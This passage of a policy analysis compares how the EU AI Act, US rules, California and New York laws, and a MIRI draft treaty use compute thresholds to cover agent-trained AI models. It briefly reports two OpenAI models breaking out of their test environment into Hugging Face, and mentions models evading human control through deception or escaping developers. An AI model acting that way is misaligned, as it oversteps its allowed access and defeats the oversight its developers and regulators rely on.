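The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that the Act established. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the training data, the compute, the types of input and output, and the number of business and other users. The criterion on benchmarks and evaluations also covers the model's adaptability, "its level of autonomy and scalability," and "the tools it has access to."

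The criterion that covers tool access is the closest the Act comes to a capability-based trigger for agents. It sets no threshold score, and the Commission must weigh it along with the other criteria. Tool access is also hard to attribute to a model, because customers often decide which tools to connect.

A designated provider's duties begin when the Commission informs it of the decision. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and detailed reasons, and can ask again six months after a refusal. The Commission can also designate a model whose provider crossed the compute threshold and failed to notify it. That provider's duties apply from the moment the model qualified, and it may face a fine.

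The Commission can designate a capable model that used little compute, but only after learning that the model exists. Designation therefore cannot replace a notice filed before training.

### Training method in the documentation

Annex XI requires providers of general-purpose models to include in their technical documentation a description of the training process, "including training methodologies and techniques," the key design choices, and "what the model is designed to optimise for." A regulator applying Cohen and colleagues' proposal would want much the same information.

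Providers must keep this documentation up to date, but they hand it over only at the request of a national authority or the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body for these models. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk. An openly released agent trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP could therefore have no such documentation.

A provider gains nothing by relabeling here. The weakness is that, for a model below the threshold, the AI Office has to suspect that the documentation is worth reading before it can find out that the provider trained the model as an agent.

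### What counts toward 10^25 FLOP

The Commission's general rule is that providers should count all computation that contributes to a model's capabilities. The guidelines give these examples:

| Computation | Counted? |
|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the weights | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training of existing weights that the new model starts from or merges | Yes |
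| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training a parent model used for distillation | No |
| Training reward models and other auxiliary models | No |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | No |
| Failed experiments and exploratory research | No |

The guidelines do not name reinforcement learning, but the rule on weight updates clearly includes it. The attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning are also private data on which it then trains, so the computation used to generate them should count too. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and the computation for all 100 counts. Rejection fine-tuning works the same way, so a developer cannot lower its total by calling its training rejection fine-tuning.

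Generating attempts can account for most of the computation used in training. Erben and colleagues cited the example of AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. It used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to choose each move through search and about 10^11 to learn from it. A rule that counted only weight updates would have missed more than 99% of the computation. They recommended including self-play for this reason and warned that a framework built around specific techniques would need constant revision.

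The rules for distillation are more lenient. A developer who trains a small model on the private outputs of a large one counts the compute used to train the small model and generate those outputs, but not the compute used to train the large model. A student model with 10^24 FLOP of its own can learn skills from a teacher model trained on 10^26 FLOP and remain far below the threshold. The Commission can then bring the student into the class only by designating it, unless the student itself matches the most advanced models.

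### A worked example

A hypothetical developer plans a model with 100 billion parameters, all active for every token. The developer will pre-train the model on 15 trillion tokens and then run 500 steps of reinforcement learning, each with three billion tokens of attempts, the step size Xiaomi reported. Training takes the usual six operations per parameter per token, and generating text takes about two.

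- Pre-training: 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 9.0 × 10^24 FLOP
- Generating the attempts: 2 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^12 = 0.3 × 10^24 FLOP
- Learning from the attempts: 6 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^12 = 0.9 × 10^24 FLOP

The total is 1.02 × 10^25 FLOP, so the developer must notify. If the developer had left out the compute used to generate attempts, the total would have been 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP and it would not have notified.

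Calling the second stage "fine-tuning" would not change the total computation. If the developer trained on only the best tenth of the attempts, the computation used for learning would fall to 0.09 × 10^24 and the total to about 9.4 × 10^24. The developer would then have no duty to notify, although it would still have trained the model to act. If it instead dropped reinforcement learning and used the same computation for more pre-training, it would have to file the same notice as in the original plan.

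The Commission also allows an error of 30% in either direction if the estimate reflects the provider's best judgment. In this example, reinforcement learning makes up about 12% of the total. A developer who estimated 8 × 10^24 in good faith would be within the margin and would not notify. This tolerance is reasonable for an estimate made before training, but it makes the threshold an unreliable way to detect the addition of an agentic stage of this size.

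### When a modifier becomes a provider

Many companies build agents from models that others have trained. The Commission considers such a company the provider of the modified model only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's working criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. A company that cannot find out or estimate that compute uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP if the original model has systemic risk. Cursor, which built Composer 2 from Kimi K2.5, could have used this fallback if Moonshot AI had declined to share Kimi K2.5's compute figures.

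If the original model has systemic risk and the modification is large enough, the law presumes that the modified model also has high-impact capabilities, and the modifier must notify the Commission. The modifier's documentation need only cover the modification.

The Commission's one-third criterion is a high bar for agentic training. Erben and colleagues report that DeepSeek used roughly 20% of the compute for its reasoning model R1 on post-training, or about a quarter of what it used on pre-training. If a different company had done the post-training, that work would have fallen below the criterion, even though it greatly improved the model's reasoning. The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion and describes it as primarily forward-looking.

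The criterion can also leave no one obliged to declare a model. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 FLOP and an unrelated company adds 2.5 × 10^24 of reinforcement learning. The total, 1.05 × 10^25, is above the threshold. But the addition is 31% of the original, so the second company is not a provider under the criterion, and the first does not have to count work that others do independently. If the second company added 3 × 10^24 instead, it would become a provider and have to count the whole 1.1 × 10^25 and notify the Commission. The Commission could still argue that the smaller addition changed the model's capabilities significantly, since the one-third figure is only indicative.

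### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers' duties have applied since August 2, 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later, as Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) reported. The Commission can now demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

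Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, a report for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, describes early pressure on the AI Office. In July 2026 OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had, on their own, broken into the AI platform Hugging Face from outside their test environment. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of this from a company blog post and urged the AI Office to use its powers more actively. An Article 52 notice would have helped little, since it contains a compute estimate and nothing about what a model does. The Act has a separate duty to report incidents. The Commission has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, through which it could learn about training methods that no notice describes.

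The EU amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus. Gao reports that the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027, or to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. The trigger for advanced models did not change. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, a consolidated text dated July 27, 2026, still sets the presumption threshold at 10^25 FLOP and shows no amendment.

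The Commission can change the 10^25 threshold. Erben and colleagues advised raising it to 10^26, a figure also used in American rules, because they thought 10^25 would cover many older models that probably pose no systemic risk. Their forecasts of how many models would exceed 10^25 at various dates up to August 2026 ranged from 25 to 2,007, which suggests how hard it is to plan a regulator's workload around a fixed threshold. Raising the threshold would reduce oversight of agentic training in particular, because the developer in the worked example would no longer have to notify, and neither would any other developer whose model reached a similar level through reinforcement learning on a mid-sized base.

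The Commission does not appear to have announced any designation based on capability alone. It has designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), but that law concerns the reach of online services and does not affect a model's classification under the AI Act.

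### Benchmarks for high-impact capabilities

Article 51 calls for "indicators and benchmarks" to assess high-impact capabilities, and Article 51(3) provides for the Commission to supplement them. To inform this work, the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), published six studies by outside experts, none of which represents the Commission's position.

The most concrete proposal is *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models* (Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren, 2025). It combines a model's results on several benchmarks into one weighted score and compares that with the score of a reference model chosen by the regulator. The weights come from principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the combination of results along which models differ most. The paper's example, fitted to more than 30 models, uses four benchmarks. The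 score is 2.60 times the result on MMLU-Pro (general knowledge), plus 3.27 times the result on GPQA Diamond (difficult science questions), 2.30 times the result on MATH Level 5 (mathematics problems) and 1.98 times the result on HumanEval (short programming tasks), minus 5.25.

OpenAI's GPT-4o, the reference in this example, scores 0.99. A hypothetical model with results of 70%, 50%, 60% and 90% would score about 1.37, so it would count as having high-impact capabilities.

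None of these four benchmarks tests an agent. Hobbhahn and colleagues recommend adding two that do: a subset of SWE-bench Verified, and MLE-bench, in which agents carry out machine-learning projects. To save money, they would run these last. In their illustrative version, a model that scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro is not tested further, nor is one that then does poorly on the science and mathematics questions. A model with modest general knowledge but strong agentic training might therefore never take the agent tests.

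The sequence also makes deliberate underperformance easier. If the invented model scored 64% on MMLU-Pro instead of 70%, its overall score would still be about 1.21, well above the reference, but it would have been excluded at the first step. Hobbhahn and colleagues expect concern for commercial reputation to discourage developers from publishing poor results. They would also forbid training on the test questions, whether to raise or lower a score, and would use the regulator's result if the regulator obtained a much better one with the same methods. They admit that developers could more easily hold back effort on agent tests, where results depend heavily on the tools and instructions given to the model.

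They propose revising the benchmarks and the reference every six months, because models soon approach the maximum score on any fixed set. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a position paper in the German parliament's lobby register, cites the same need to keep replacing benchmarks as a reason to keep a compute-based trigger for now, with a capability-based route as an option. Another of the six studies, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes combining capability triggers with safety benchmarks, which it describes as still in development.

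The Commission could correct the bias against agents without waiting for better benchmarks. Providers already have to record their training techniques under Annex XI, so the AI Office could request that record first and send any model with substantial agentic training straight to the agent tests.

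## United States rules from Executive Order 14110 to California and New York

The main American rules for advanced AI models share a threshold of 10^26 operations of training compute, ten times the level at which the European Union presumes high-impact capabilities. Their drafters also tried other conditions, including self-supervised training, dangerous abilities, benchmark performance and distillation, but most of these never determined who had to report.

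### The two definitions in Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It imposed reporting duties on companies developing "dual-use foundation models" and defined that term twice. Under the broad definition, a model had to meet all of these conditions:

- Its developer trained it on broad data.
- It generally uses self-supervision, in which a model learns by predicting parts of its own training data.
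- It has at least tens of billions of parameters.
- It is useful in a wide range of contexts.
- It performs at a high level on tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or someone could easily modify it to do so.

The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make or obtain weapons of mass destruction, enabling powerful cyberattacks by finding software flaws automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model met the definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop users from using these abilities.

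Executive Order 14110's definition of a dual-use foundation model was a hybrid trigger that required method, size and ability together. The method condition described pre-training, whether or not the developer later trained the model to act. The size condition would have excluded a model of a few billion parameters, however much it had learned from a stronger one. The ability condition came closest to covering agents because it included abilities that someone could easily add. It might therefore have covered a base model that needed only a little agentic training to become dangerous, but nobody could have applied it with confidence before the model existed.

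The order therefore required the Department of Commerce to write precise technical conditions and keep them up to date. Until it did, an interim definition applied to any model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that compute was the only test for the reporting duty for general-purpose models. A model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations was exempt even if it was highly capable at hacking, while the duty covered a harmless model trained with 1.1 × 10^26. The paper suggests that the drafters chose 10^26 partly because the most capable models of the time had used 5 × 10^25 or less, so any model above the threshold would be unfamiliar.

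### Reports on planned training

The reporting duty applied to companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a covered model, so it could begin before training did. Companies had to tell the government about their current and planned training, who held the model's weights, how they protected both the training and the weights, and what red-teaming had found. Until the government issued guidance on red-teaming, companies had to include any results on finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication. The order thus required companies to report on agentic abilities but did not use those abilities to determine which companies had to report.

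In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security published a draft rule to make the reports regular. A company would notify the bureau each quarter if it was conducting a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned one within six months. The bureau would then send questions, which the company would have 30 days to answer. The department kept compute as the trigger, though it could have chosen a different kind of condition. The bureau could have used its follow-up questions to find out whether a planned run included agentic training.

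The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025.

### SB 1047 and the change from "or" to "and"

California's legislature had considered SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener. It would have required developers of "covered models" to adopt safety measures before training, including the ability to shut the model down completely. Developers would therefore have needed to know before training whether the bill applied.

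The version that the state senate passed in May 2024 covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that it "could reasonably be expected" to perform as well as a model trained above that threshold in 2024, judged by the usual benchmarks of general performance.

The second condition was meant to keep the bill from going out of date as algorithms improved. Its reference point was fixed in 2024, so it would have covered more models each year. If better algorithms double the value of a training budget every nine months, a developer in late 2026 needs only about 10^25 operations to match a 10^26 model from mid-2024. The clause would by now have covered models down to roughly the European threshold. (The European test of capability moves with the state of the art instead.)

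The clause suited agents less well. It concerned what a developer could expect from a given quantity of compute. A developer that trained a small model on a stronger model's outputs could have argued that the model's performance came from the data and that nobody would expect it from so little compute. Benchmarks of general performance might also have missed a model that was unremarkable at answering questions but very good at carrying out long tasks.

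The state assembly then amended the bill repeatedly. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* attributes this to pushback from stakeholders who argued that the bill would stifle innovation, but does not name them. The final text replaced the performance condition with a cost condition. To be covered, a model had to both exceed 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, at average market prices for cloud computing.

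| Hypothetical model | May 2024 text | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $200 million | Covered | Covered |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, costing $80 million after prices fall | Covered | Not covered |
| 2 × 10^25 operations, expected to match a 10^26 model of 2024 | Covered | Not covered |

The May text used an alternative condition, which can only add models to a definition, to avoid missing capable models that used little compute. The final text used a joint condition, which can only remove models, to avoid covering cheap models that used a lot of compute.

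The cost condition made no difference at first, because training with 10^26 operations already cost more than $100 million. The two thresholds coincide at a price of $1 per 10^18 operations. If the price fell to 50 cents, a model could use up to 2 × 10^26 operations without being covered, which would effectively double the compute threshold without a vote or regulation.

The bill's final text also covered a model made by fine-tuning a covered model, if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. This was a separate trigger for companies that build on other people's models. The bill did not define fine-tuning by its purpose, so a large agentic training stage would probably have counted. A stage of 2.5 × 10^25 operations would have been below the threshold, regardless of its effect on the model's abilities.

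### The veto and the report that followed

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the successor bill, quotes his veto message. He thought a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller, specialized models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in a high-risk setting.

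The objection about size applies more strongly to the final text than to the May 2024 version, which would have covered some smaller models. Neither version would have done much about specialized models. A drug-discovery tool such as MegaSyn would do badly on a test of general knowledge.

Newsom asked three academics, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how the state should regulate such models. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), describes thresholds as "often imperfect but necessary tools" and advises lawmakers to decide what a policy is for before choosing one. Existing thresholds differ in how early a developer can apply them, how easy they are to measure and whether an outsider can check the result. Because policies have different aims, Bommasani and colleagues reject a single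 metric for all policies. For instance, the number of people using a model may be a sensible trigger for reporting accidents, but it would be useless for a notice before training.

They also recommend that lawmakers provide a way to replace the metric as well as adjust its value, citing the European Commission's power to designate models under the AI Act as an example. This matters for agentic training because if post-training makes compute a poor guide to ability, no adjustment of the 10^26 figure will fully correct the problem.

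### California's SB 53

California enacted SB 53, a narrower bill by Wiener, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. The text in AGORA's archive of AI laws, *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a "frontier model" as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model is one trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many different tasks. The definition of a frontier model has no cost condition and no alternative threshold based on capability.

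The compute total includes the original training run and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that the developer applies to an earlier foundation model. This clause is not a method-based trigger, because it mentions reinforcement learning only to include its compute in the total. A developer could not exclude that compute by calling the technique something else, since the clause also covers "other material modifications."

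Suppose the developer in the AI Act example, which combined pre-training with 500 steps of reinforcement learning, used ten times as much compute at every stage. Its total would be 1.02 × 10^26, just above the threshold, or 9.9 × 10^25, just below it, if generating the attempts did not count. "Computing for" reinforcement learning most naturally includes generating the attempts, since they are an essential part of it, but the Act lacks detailed counting rules like those the European Commission has published for the AI Act.

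It is less clear whether the Act covers a company that modifies someone else's model. If one company trains a model with 8 × 10^25 operations and another adds 2.5 × 10^25 of agentic training, the total exceeds 10^26. The resulting model appears to be a frontier model, because the count includes the original run. But the Act defines a "frontier developer" as a person who trains such a model and who "has used, or intends to use" the required amount of compute. The second company could argue that it is not covered because it used only 2.5 × 10^25 operations. A regulator could reply that the Act defines the required amount to include the original run. *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (Cooley, 2026), a law firm's comparison of the two states' rules, advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether they are covered.

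Because the definition includes anyone who has started training and intends to pass the threshold, a company can become a frontier developer on the first day of a run. It does not have to notify anyone that day. Its main reporting duties begin at later points:

- When it releases a new or substantially modified model to others, it must publish a short report with facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses.
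- When a critical safety incident occurs, it must tell the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

A "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also publish a framework for identifying and managing catastrophic risk and include summaries of its risk assessments in each release report. The Act's definition of catastrophic risk includes mass harm from a model that carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escapes its developer's control. The framework must describe the thresholds the company uses to decide whether a model has capabilities that could cause such harm. The legislature let companies set these capability thresholds and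 used compute and revenue to decide which companies must set them.

Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, a large frontier developer must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. The summaries are confidential. They are the most likely way for California to learn about a powerful agent that a company uses for months without releasing it, although the agent will already exist by then. The Act doesn't require the summaries to describe how the company trained the model.

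The revenue condition leaves a gap. A new company with billions of dollars in investment and no sales could train an agent with 3 × 10^26 operations and use it only for its own research. It would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to provide internal-use summaries. It would not have to provide a release report either, because it had released nothing. It would still have to report a critical incident, and the Act's whistleblower protections would cover its staff.

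Earlier versions of SB 53 covered more companies. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments raised the revenue condition from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold. The committee describes these changes as a response to the bill's opponents. The Act states that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that California may then need another law.

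### New York's trigger for distilled models

New York went further than California in naming a technique. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The original text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), gave two ways for a model to count as a frontier model:

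- The developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations, at a compute cost above $100 million.
- The developer produced it by "knowledge distillation" from a model of that kind, at a compute cost above $5 million.

The second route covered distilled models below the main compute threshold. At $1 per 10^18 operations, $5 million buys 5 × 10^24 operations, so the clause could have covered a distilled model that used one twentieth of that threshold.

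The Act defined knowledge distillation as any *supervised* learning technique that uses a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one with "similar or equivalent capabilities". A developer could have avoided this definition by training a student of the same size as the teacher, or by having the teacher score the student's attempts and training the student by reinforcement learning. This reverses the usual relabeling problem, because a developer would have been safer calling its method "reinforcement learning".

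The phrase "similar or equivalent capabilities" made this trigger a hybrid of method and capability, but the Act did not specify how to measure similarity. If a student model matched its teacher at repairing software but was much weaker on history, its developer could have argued that the two were not equivalent.

The Act's restriction of its duties to "large developers" was a more serious limit. A large developer had to have trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on compute for frontier models. A start-up that distilled a single model for $6 million would have made a frontier model but had no duties under the Act. It would have needed to distill 17 such models, for $102 million, to be covered. In practice, the clause mainly extended the duties of companies that were already covered to smaller models.

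The Act also counted only the cost of the "final training run". The drafters probably wanted to exclude failed experiments, but the phrase is harder to apply to a model trained in several stages. If pre-training cost $95 million and a later round of reinforcement learning cost $20 million, a developer could have argued that neither run alone passed $100 million.

Hochul signed the amended Act on March 27, 2026, and Cooley confirms that the amendment removed both the distillation clause and the cost condition. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026), matches California's on compute, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and the $500 million revenue condition. A distilled model now counts only if its own training passes 10^26 operations, however closely it matches its teacher. The amended Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

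### Notices before training in New York

An earlier draft from the New York State Senate came closer to a duty to declare training. It applied to anyone who was not yet a large developer but planned a training run that would make them one. Before starting the run, they had to write a safety and security protocol and send the state a redacted copy. The trigger was planned spending, which a developer knows in advance. The protocol did not have to include testing procedures, since there was no model yet to test. The legislature removed this duty before passing the bill.

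The 2026 amendment added a different filing, a disclosure statement. Under the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in New York without a current statement. The developer must renew it every two years, or sooner if the facts change materially or the model changes ownership. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day. California has no equivalent filing requirement.

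Because the rule covers development, a company that trains in New York needs the statement on file while the training is under way. The Act requires the statement to give the company's names, addresses, major owners and contacts, which would identify who is training frontier models but not describe the models. However, the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office". The office is a new body within the Department of Financial Services that will administer the Act, and it may also consider additional reporting requirements if they would help safety and transparency.

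The office could plausibly use these powers to ask whether a company plans to reward a model for completing multi-step tasks, and how much compute it will devote to that. It would not need to change the definition of a frontier model. A company could object that the statement is meant to identify developers, so the office would have a stronger legal position if it issued a regulation first. Even then, only companies that already meet the compute and revenue conditions would have to answer.

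New York also adopted California's internal-use summaries, but the office must agree to any schedule other than every three months. The original Act instead counted a company's own use of a model as deployment, unless the use was for training, developing or evaluating models. A company would therefore have had to adopt and publish its safety protocol before using an agent internally for any other purpose.

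### Who can change the definition

American drafters have given progressively less power over these definitions to agencies.

| Rule | Body responsible | Power over the definition |
|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Department of Commerce | Choose and update the technical conditions |
| SB 1047, final text | Government Operations Agency | Set the compute figures, but not the cost conditions |
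| SB 53, earlier version | Attorney General | Adjust by regulation which developers are covered |
| SB 53, as enacted | Department of Technology | Advise the legislature each year |
| RAISE Act, as amended | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Recommend changes in a yearly report from 2028 |

California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations by January 1, 2027. It invited comments on the definitions until June 1, 2026, according to its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page. SB 53 requires the department to consider whether developers can determine before training that they are covered, how simple that determination is, and whether outsiders can verify it. The department must also follow any federal definition that is consistent with the Act's purposes.

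According to the Assembly committee's analysis, the department may recommend criteria based on capabilities, since compute may not remain the best proxy for catastrophic risk. However, the three considerations in the Act favor compute, which does better than measured ability on each. Only the legislature can change the law, but the department could propose a second, lower compute threshold for models with substantial agentic training, similar to the two-level scheme in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*.

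Congress could give a federal agency more power, but it would have to write the statute carefully because courts no longer have to accept an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court ended that rule, known as Chevron deference, in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and courts now follow an agency's reading only if it persuades them.

*Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* illustrates the change with a dispute over electric motors. A federal statute required the Department of Energy to set efficiency standards for a "small electric motor" but did not expressly authorize the department to define the term further. In 2010 the department defined it to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that anything above 1 horsepower was too powerful to be small. The court found the statute ambiguous and the department's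 reading reasonable, so it upheld the rule. Today a court would probably decide for itself which reading was better.

The same could happen with a federal version of SB 1047's May 2024 text. An agency would want to announce each year how much compute now produces the performance of a 10^26 model from 2024. Unless the statute expressly gave it that task, a developer just above the new figure could challenge it in court. The risk of a lawsuit might also make the agency more cautious about updates. Express authority largely solves this problem. According to the paper, a statute that directed the Commerce Department to define the term, as the executive order did, would probably be safe.

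If Congress allowed an agency to revise "the compute threshold", the agency might be unable to add a condition about training method or ability, even after a breakthrough made compute a poor guide. A very broad grant of authority is also risky, because courts use the major questions doctrine and the nondelegation doctrine to limit how much important policy Congress can leave to agencies, and the Supreme Court may tighten the nondelegation doctrine. A statute that named the kinds of condition an agency may use, including agentic training, and explained their purpose would be easier to defend than a broad grant.

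Changing a federal rule can also be slow. An agency must normally publish a proposed change, take comments and respond to them, which can take from several months to several years. White House review of significant rules typically adds several months. Agencies can skip some steps for good cause, as the Bureau of Industry and Security did in October 2023 when it waived a 30-day waiting period for controls on chip exports to China. Congress could also set a deadline or shorten the comment period. Otherwise, a developer could plan, train and release an agent while the agency was still revising the definition meant to cover it.

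## A draft treaty that limits compute and bans some research

California's and New York's laws apply only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that wants governments to halt work on superintelligence, would forbid training at a hundredth of that scale. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) present the treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They propose a coalition led by the United States and China that would stop anyone from building superintelligence until the risks are under control, which could take decades. They define superintelligence as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They concede that neither government is worried enough to sign the treaty today.

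The draft relies mainly on compute limits and a ban on certain research. The limits determine which training runs a developer must declare and which it may not carry out. The ban would keep better methods from making those limits useless.

### The compute limits

| Computation used in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No declaration or oversight |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Declaration, approval in advance, monitoring |
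| More than 10^24 FLOP | Forbidden |
| More than 10^23 FLOP of post-training | Forbidden |

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do. But MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that by the time a developer has a model to test, the model may be impossible to contain.

The limit of 10^24 FLOP is slightly below what developers used to train strong open models of 2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24) and gpt-oss-120b (5 × 10^24). A training run at the limit cost about a million dollars. The limit is low because nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would need, and because algorithms would improve in the year or two before a treaty took effect. MIRI calls the limit a gamble that nobody could train a superintelligence with 10^24 FLOP using the algorithms and data available when the treaty begins.

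The reasons for 10^22 are more practical. Hobbyists would not cross it by accident, because reaching it would take about a week on sixteen H100s, Nvidia chips that together cost about $500,000 in 2025. Models trained at that scale have also seemed harmless so far.

The separate limit on post-training is aimed at models that already exist. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had published the weights of many of them. A treaty could not stop people from using these models, but it could stop them from modifying them heavily. This explains why the draft has a separate limit but not why the limit is 10^23 FLOP. MIRI acknowledges that researchers understand less about how post-training compute affects performance than about how pre-training compute does.

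A relabeled training stage would still be subject to some limits, because the treaty defines a training run as any process that optimizes a model's parameters, including fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and self-play. The Coalition Technical Body, the agency that would run the treaty, could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology.

### What a developer must declare

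The draft treaty requires governments to report every run above 10^22 FLOP to the Technical Body before the run starts. The report must include all the training code and data, and an estimate of total compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the training site must both approve the run in writing. The Technical Body can then ask for copies of the partly trained model and order a pause if the model shows worrying abilities. It can also test finished models and use the results to revise the compute limits.

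Compute therefore triggers the declaration, which includes the training method. These inspectors would see which tasks a developer had chosen and how it rewarded the model for completing them, whereas the EU's notice contains little more than a compute estimate.

Declared runs may use only techniques on a whitelist kept by the Technical Body. MIRI expects this to allow methods that existed before the treaty. Current agentic training would then probably remain legal within the compute limits, and only new methods of doing it would be forbidden. A whitelist also reverses the incentive to relabel, because a technique with an unfamiliar name would be illegal. A developer would instead try to pass off a new technique as an old one, and inspectors with the full code would have a reasonable chance of noticing.

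The scheme depends on knowing where the chips are. Each country would have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s into declared facilities, where the Technical Body could post inspectors, install cameras, measure power use and rerun declared work to check the declarations. Smaller clusters could stay unmonitored. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP. At the same speed, the chips would reach the post-training limit in about ten weeks, so a small hidden cluster threatens that limit much more than the limit on whole runs.

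### The ban on research

Models improve through both compute and algorithms, so a limit on compute alone would still allow progress through algorithms. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A single invention can reduce it by more than that. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, reduced it by a factor of about seven.

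The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- improvements in training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the compute needed
- methods of training across scattered sites that would allow superintelligence to emerge outside monitored facilities, and methods designed to evade the compute limits
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
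- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

The Technical Body's Research Controls division would classify each restricted activity as controlled or banned. Controlled research could continue if the national government monitored it and made it available to the division. Nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on specific applications, such as drug discovery or robots for particular tasks, would stay legal if it did not advance general abilities.

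This is a rule about methods, but the first item identifies the forbidden methods by their effect on capability, so researchers would have to predict that effect before doing the work. This can be difficult. For example, the Google researchers who introduced the transformer in 2017 tested it mainly on translation, a specific application. The draft also leaves "significantly" and "dramatically" undefined.

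*Article VIII*, a version of the article on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, avoids those words. It covers any change to the methods used to create frontier models that would improve capabilities or efficiency, and all research into kinds of AI other than machine learning. This broader rule is easier to apply, but it would restrict a doctoral student who found a way to cut training time by 1%.

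Either version would probably cover major improvements in agentic training. Scher and colleagues single out innovations that make much better use of fine-tuning or inference as a serious risk to the treaty because they might arrive with little warning.

### Who decides, and how anyone would check

Every member country would send a representative to the Research Controls division, which would interpret the categories, answer researchers' questions and revise the definitions. If delay would endanger security, the Technical Body's director-general could immediately change the boundaries of restricted research or a compute limit. The change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. This process would be much faster than American rulemaking. However, the Council would at first consist of only the United States and China and would decide by consensus, so either country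 could block a permanent tightening.

Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear secrecy as a precedent. Since 1946, US law has treated information about making atomic weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in private industry, and a federal agency decides in practice which information this covers. Whether this is compatible with free speech remains unsettled, because the government dropped the 1979 case that might have decided it.

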